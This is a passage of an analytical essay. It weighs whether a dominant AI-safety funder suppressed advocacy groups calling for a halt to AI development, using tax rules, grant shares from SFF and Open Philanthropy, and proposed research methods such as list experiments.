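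Tax law explains part of the gap in money. *Stop donating to AI safety research* calculates that a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) is about $659,000 poorer after the federal deduction. A 501(c)(4) would receive only $659,000 for the same personal cost. That would shrink gifts by about a third, which is too little to explain a gap of nine-tenths or more. The limits on foundations and donor-advised funds matter much more.

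Tax does not seem to be the whole explanation, because PauseAI US and Lightcone, both 501(c)(3)s, also came close to running out of money. One commenter on the same post thought that nearly all 501(c)(3) advocacy groups were short of money, with the possible exception of MIRI, because most big funders disliked advocacy about extinction.

SFF's 2025 recommendations offer one way to separate judgment from pressure, because SFF did not take direction from Moskovitz, Tuna or their adviser, and its process let a single enthusiastic evaluator support a controversial group. That year it recommended about $1.3 million, or 3.8 percent of its total, for two lobbying organizations, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. That is only slightly above the 2.5 percent guess for the whole field. Adding MIRI, which does little lobbying, raises SFF's share to 8.4 percent.

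Even SFF, whose main donor wants strict limits on AI, gave most of its money to other work. That supports the view that grantmakers broadly agree about the merits, but does not prove it. SFF could choose only among the groups that existed and applied, and earlier funders had helped determine which ones those were.

The field's leaders may not fully agree with how the money is divided. CeSIA's head cites a survey from a February 2026 summit in which AI safety leaders put advocacy, policy and governance at the top of their priorities. But that answer combines lobbying with the policy research that Coefficient already funds generously, so it doesn't show that the leaders want to move money from researchers to campaigners.

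### The best case that pressure is weak

The most persuasive evidence comes from grants to people who disagreed with the funder. Open Philanthropy kept increasing its support for MIRI while doubting MIRI's research, and several of Open Philanthropy's later grantees criticized AI companies. Good Ventures' grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that it did not refuse on principle to fund lobbying.

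The Center for AI Policy's own mistakes could also explain its closure. Even MIRI, which is very unlikely to have objected to bold demands, turned it down.

On this account, groups with unpopular strategies have to persuade donors, as every other group does, and those that persuaded some survived. By 2026, the donor that was supposedly suppressing them was funding part of their work.

Open Philanthropy's known grants to MIRI all came before MIRI called for a halt, and Moskovitz's gifts came in 2026, when he was giving far more to almost everything. Neither the grants nor the gifts show how the dominant funder would have treated a new group that demanded a halt in 2023 and had no other rich supporter.

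### The best case that pressure is strong

The surviving organizations needed luck that few groups could expect. Money from cryptocurrency fortunes went to MIRI and probably, through the Future of Life Institute, to PauseAI, while Tallinn helped both groups and Lightcone. If he, Buterin and one anonymous investor had spent their money on something else, very few of these organizations might have survived, even if the dominant funder had acted the same way.

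The Center for AI Policy had no comparable backer after its early donors left, and it closed even though its demands were milder. Strong pressure produces the same pattern in the invented example, in which only groups with outside money survive.

There is also some direct testimony, including Moskovitz's acknowledgment that his decisions had a chilling effect. If most pressure works by making people cautious, through sincere agreement within a narrow circle, or by leading people to drop plans before writing them down, it would leave very little evidence and hardly change the number of organizations that stay open.

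If silence is evidence of funder pressure, then open criticism has to be evidence against it, and there has been a fair amount of criticism. People who treat both as signs of pressure will find pressure whether groups criticize the funder or stay silent. The survivors' luck shows that the groups were vulnerable, but not that the dominant funder was hostile to them, because nearly every nonprofit depends on a few generous people.

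Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI fits both accounts. It is hard to reconcile with a lasting personal objection to campaigns for a halt, but it also shows how much one man's preferences can affect such groups, in this case by helping them.

### Records that could decide between them

Rejected applications would be the most useful records. Reviewers from outside the field could score old proposals without knowing who wrote them or what the funder decided. If proposals of similar quality failed more often when they called for a pause or ban, strategy affected the decisions. The correspondence might then show whether the objection came from the donors, the adviser's staff or the lawyers. For MIRI, it would be enough to know whether the organization applied for a renewal around 2022 and how the funder answered.

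MIRI's April 2026 list of contributors shows $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, about $1.2 million more than the October 2025 list. The totals can include matching funds, so MIRI may have changed how it counts old gifts. But if the increase is a new grant, then Open Philanthropy also supported MIRI after its turn to advocacy, which would weaken the case that funder pressure was strong. MIRI's own records could show which explanation is correct.

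Accepted applications would help too, because if a funder sets a higher bar for advocacy than for research, the advocacy it barely approves should turn out better, on average, than the research it barely approves. Open Philanthropy told the Center for AI Policy that its bar for 501(c)(4)s was especially high, so comparing the two could show whether the difference was justified. But as Campos and Schiff point out, some of the dangers the field works on lie in the future, so there is little feedback on which strategies succeed.

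The withdrawals of 2024 are the closest real match to the list of 20 groups in the invented example, because Good Ventures decided which areas to leave before anyone knew what would happen to the organizations in them. With the full list, researchers could count how many closed, shrank or found new donors within two years, rather than picking well-known cases. But only the donors, their adviser and the affected grantees know most of the names.

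To measure changes in grantees' messages, researchers could compare the size of grants before and after public criticism of Moskovitz or Good Ventures. They could also use a list experiment, a survey method for sensitive subjects. Half of the grantees would see four harmless statements and report only how many were true of them. The other half would do the same with a fifth statement added, that they had once withheld a criticism to protect a grant. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, researchers could estimate that about 30 percent had done so, without identifying any of them. But with 100 people in each half, the margin of error could be almost as large as the result, so the survey would detect only very widespread self-censorship.

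SFF's files may be the best available substitute for records of groups that were never founded. SFF received about 200 proposals in its 2026 round, some presumably from people who never approached Coefficient. Researchers could ask those applicants why they hadn't, and find out what happened to the projects SFF turned down. The files would still omit people who gave up before writing to any funder, whom researchers could find only by asking around.
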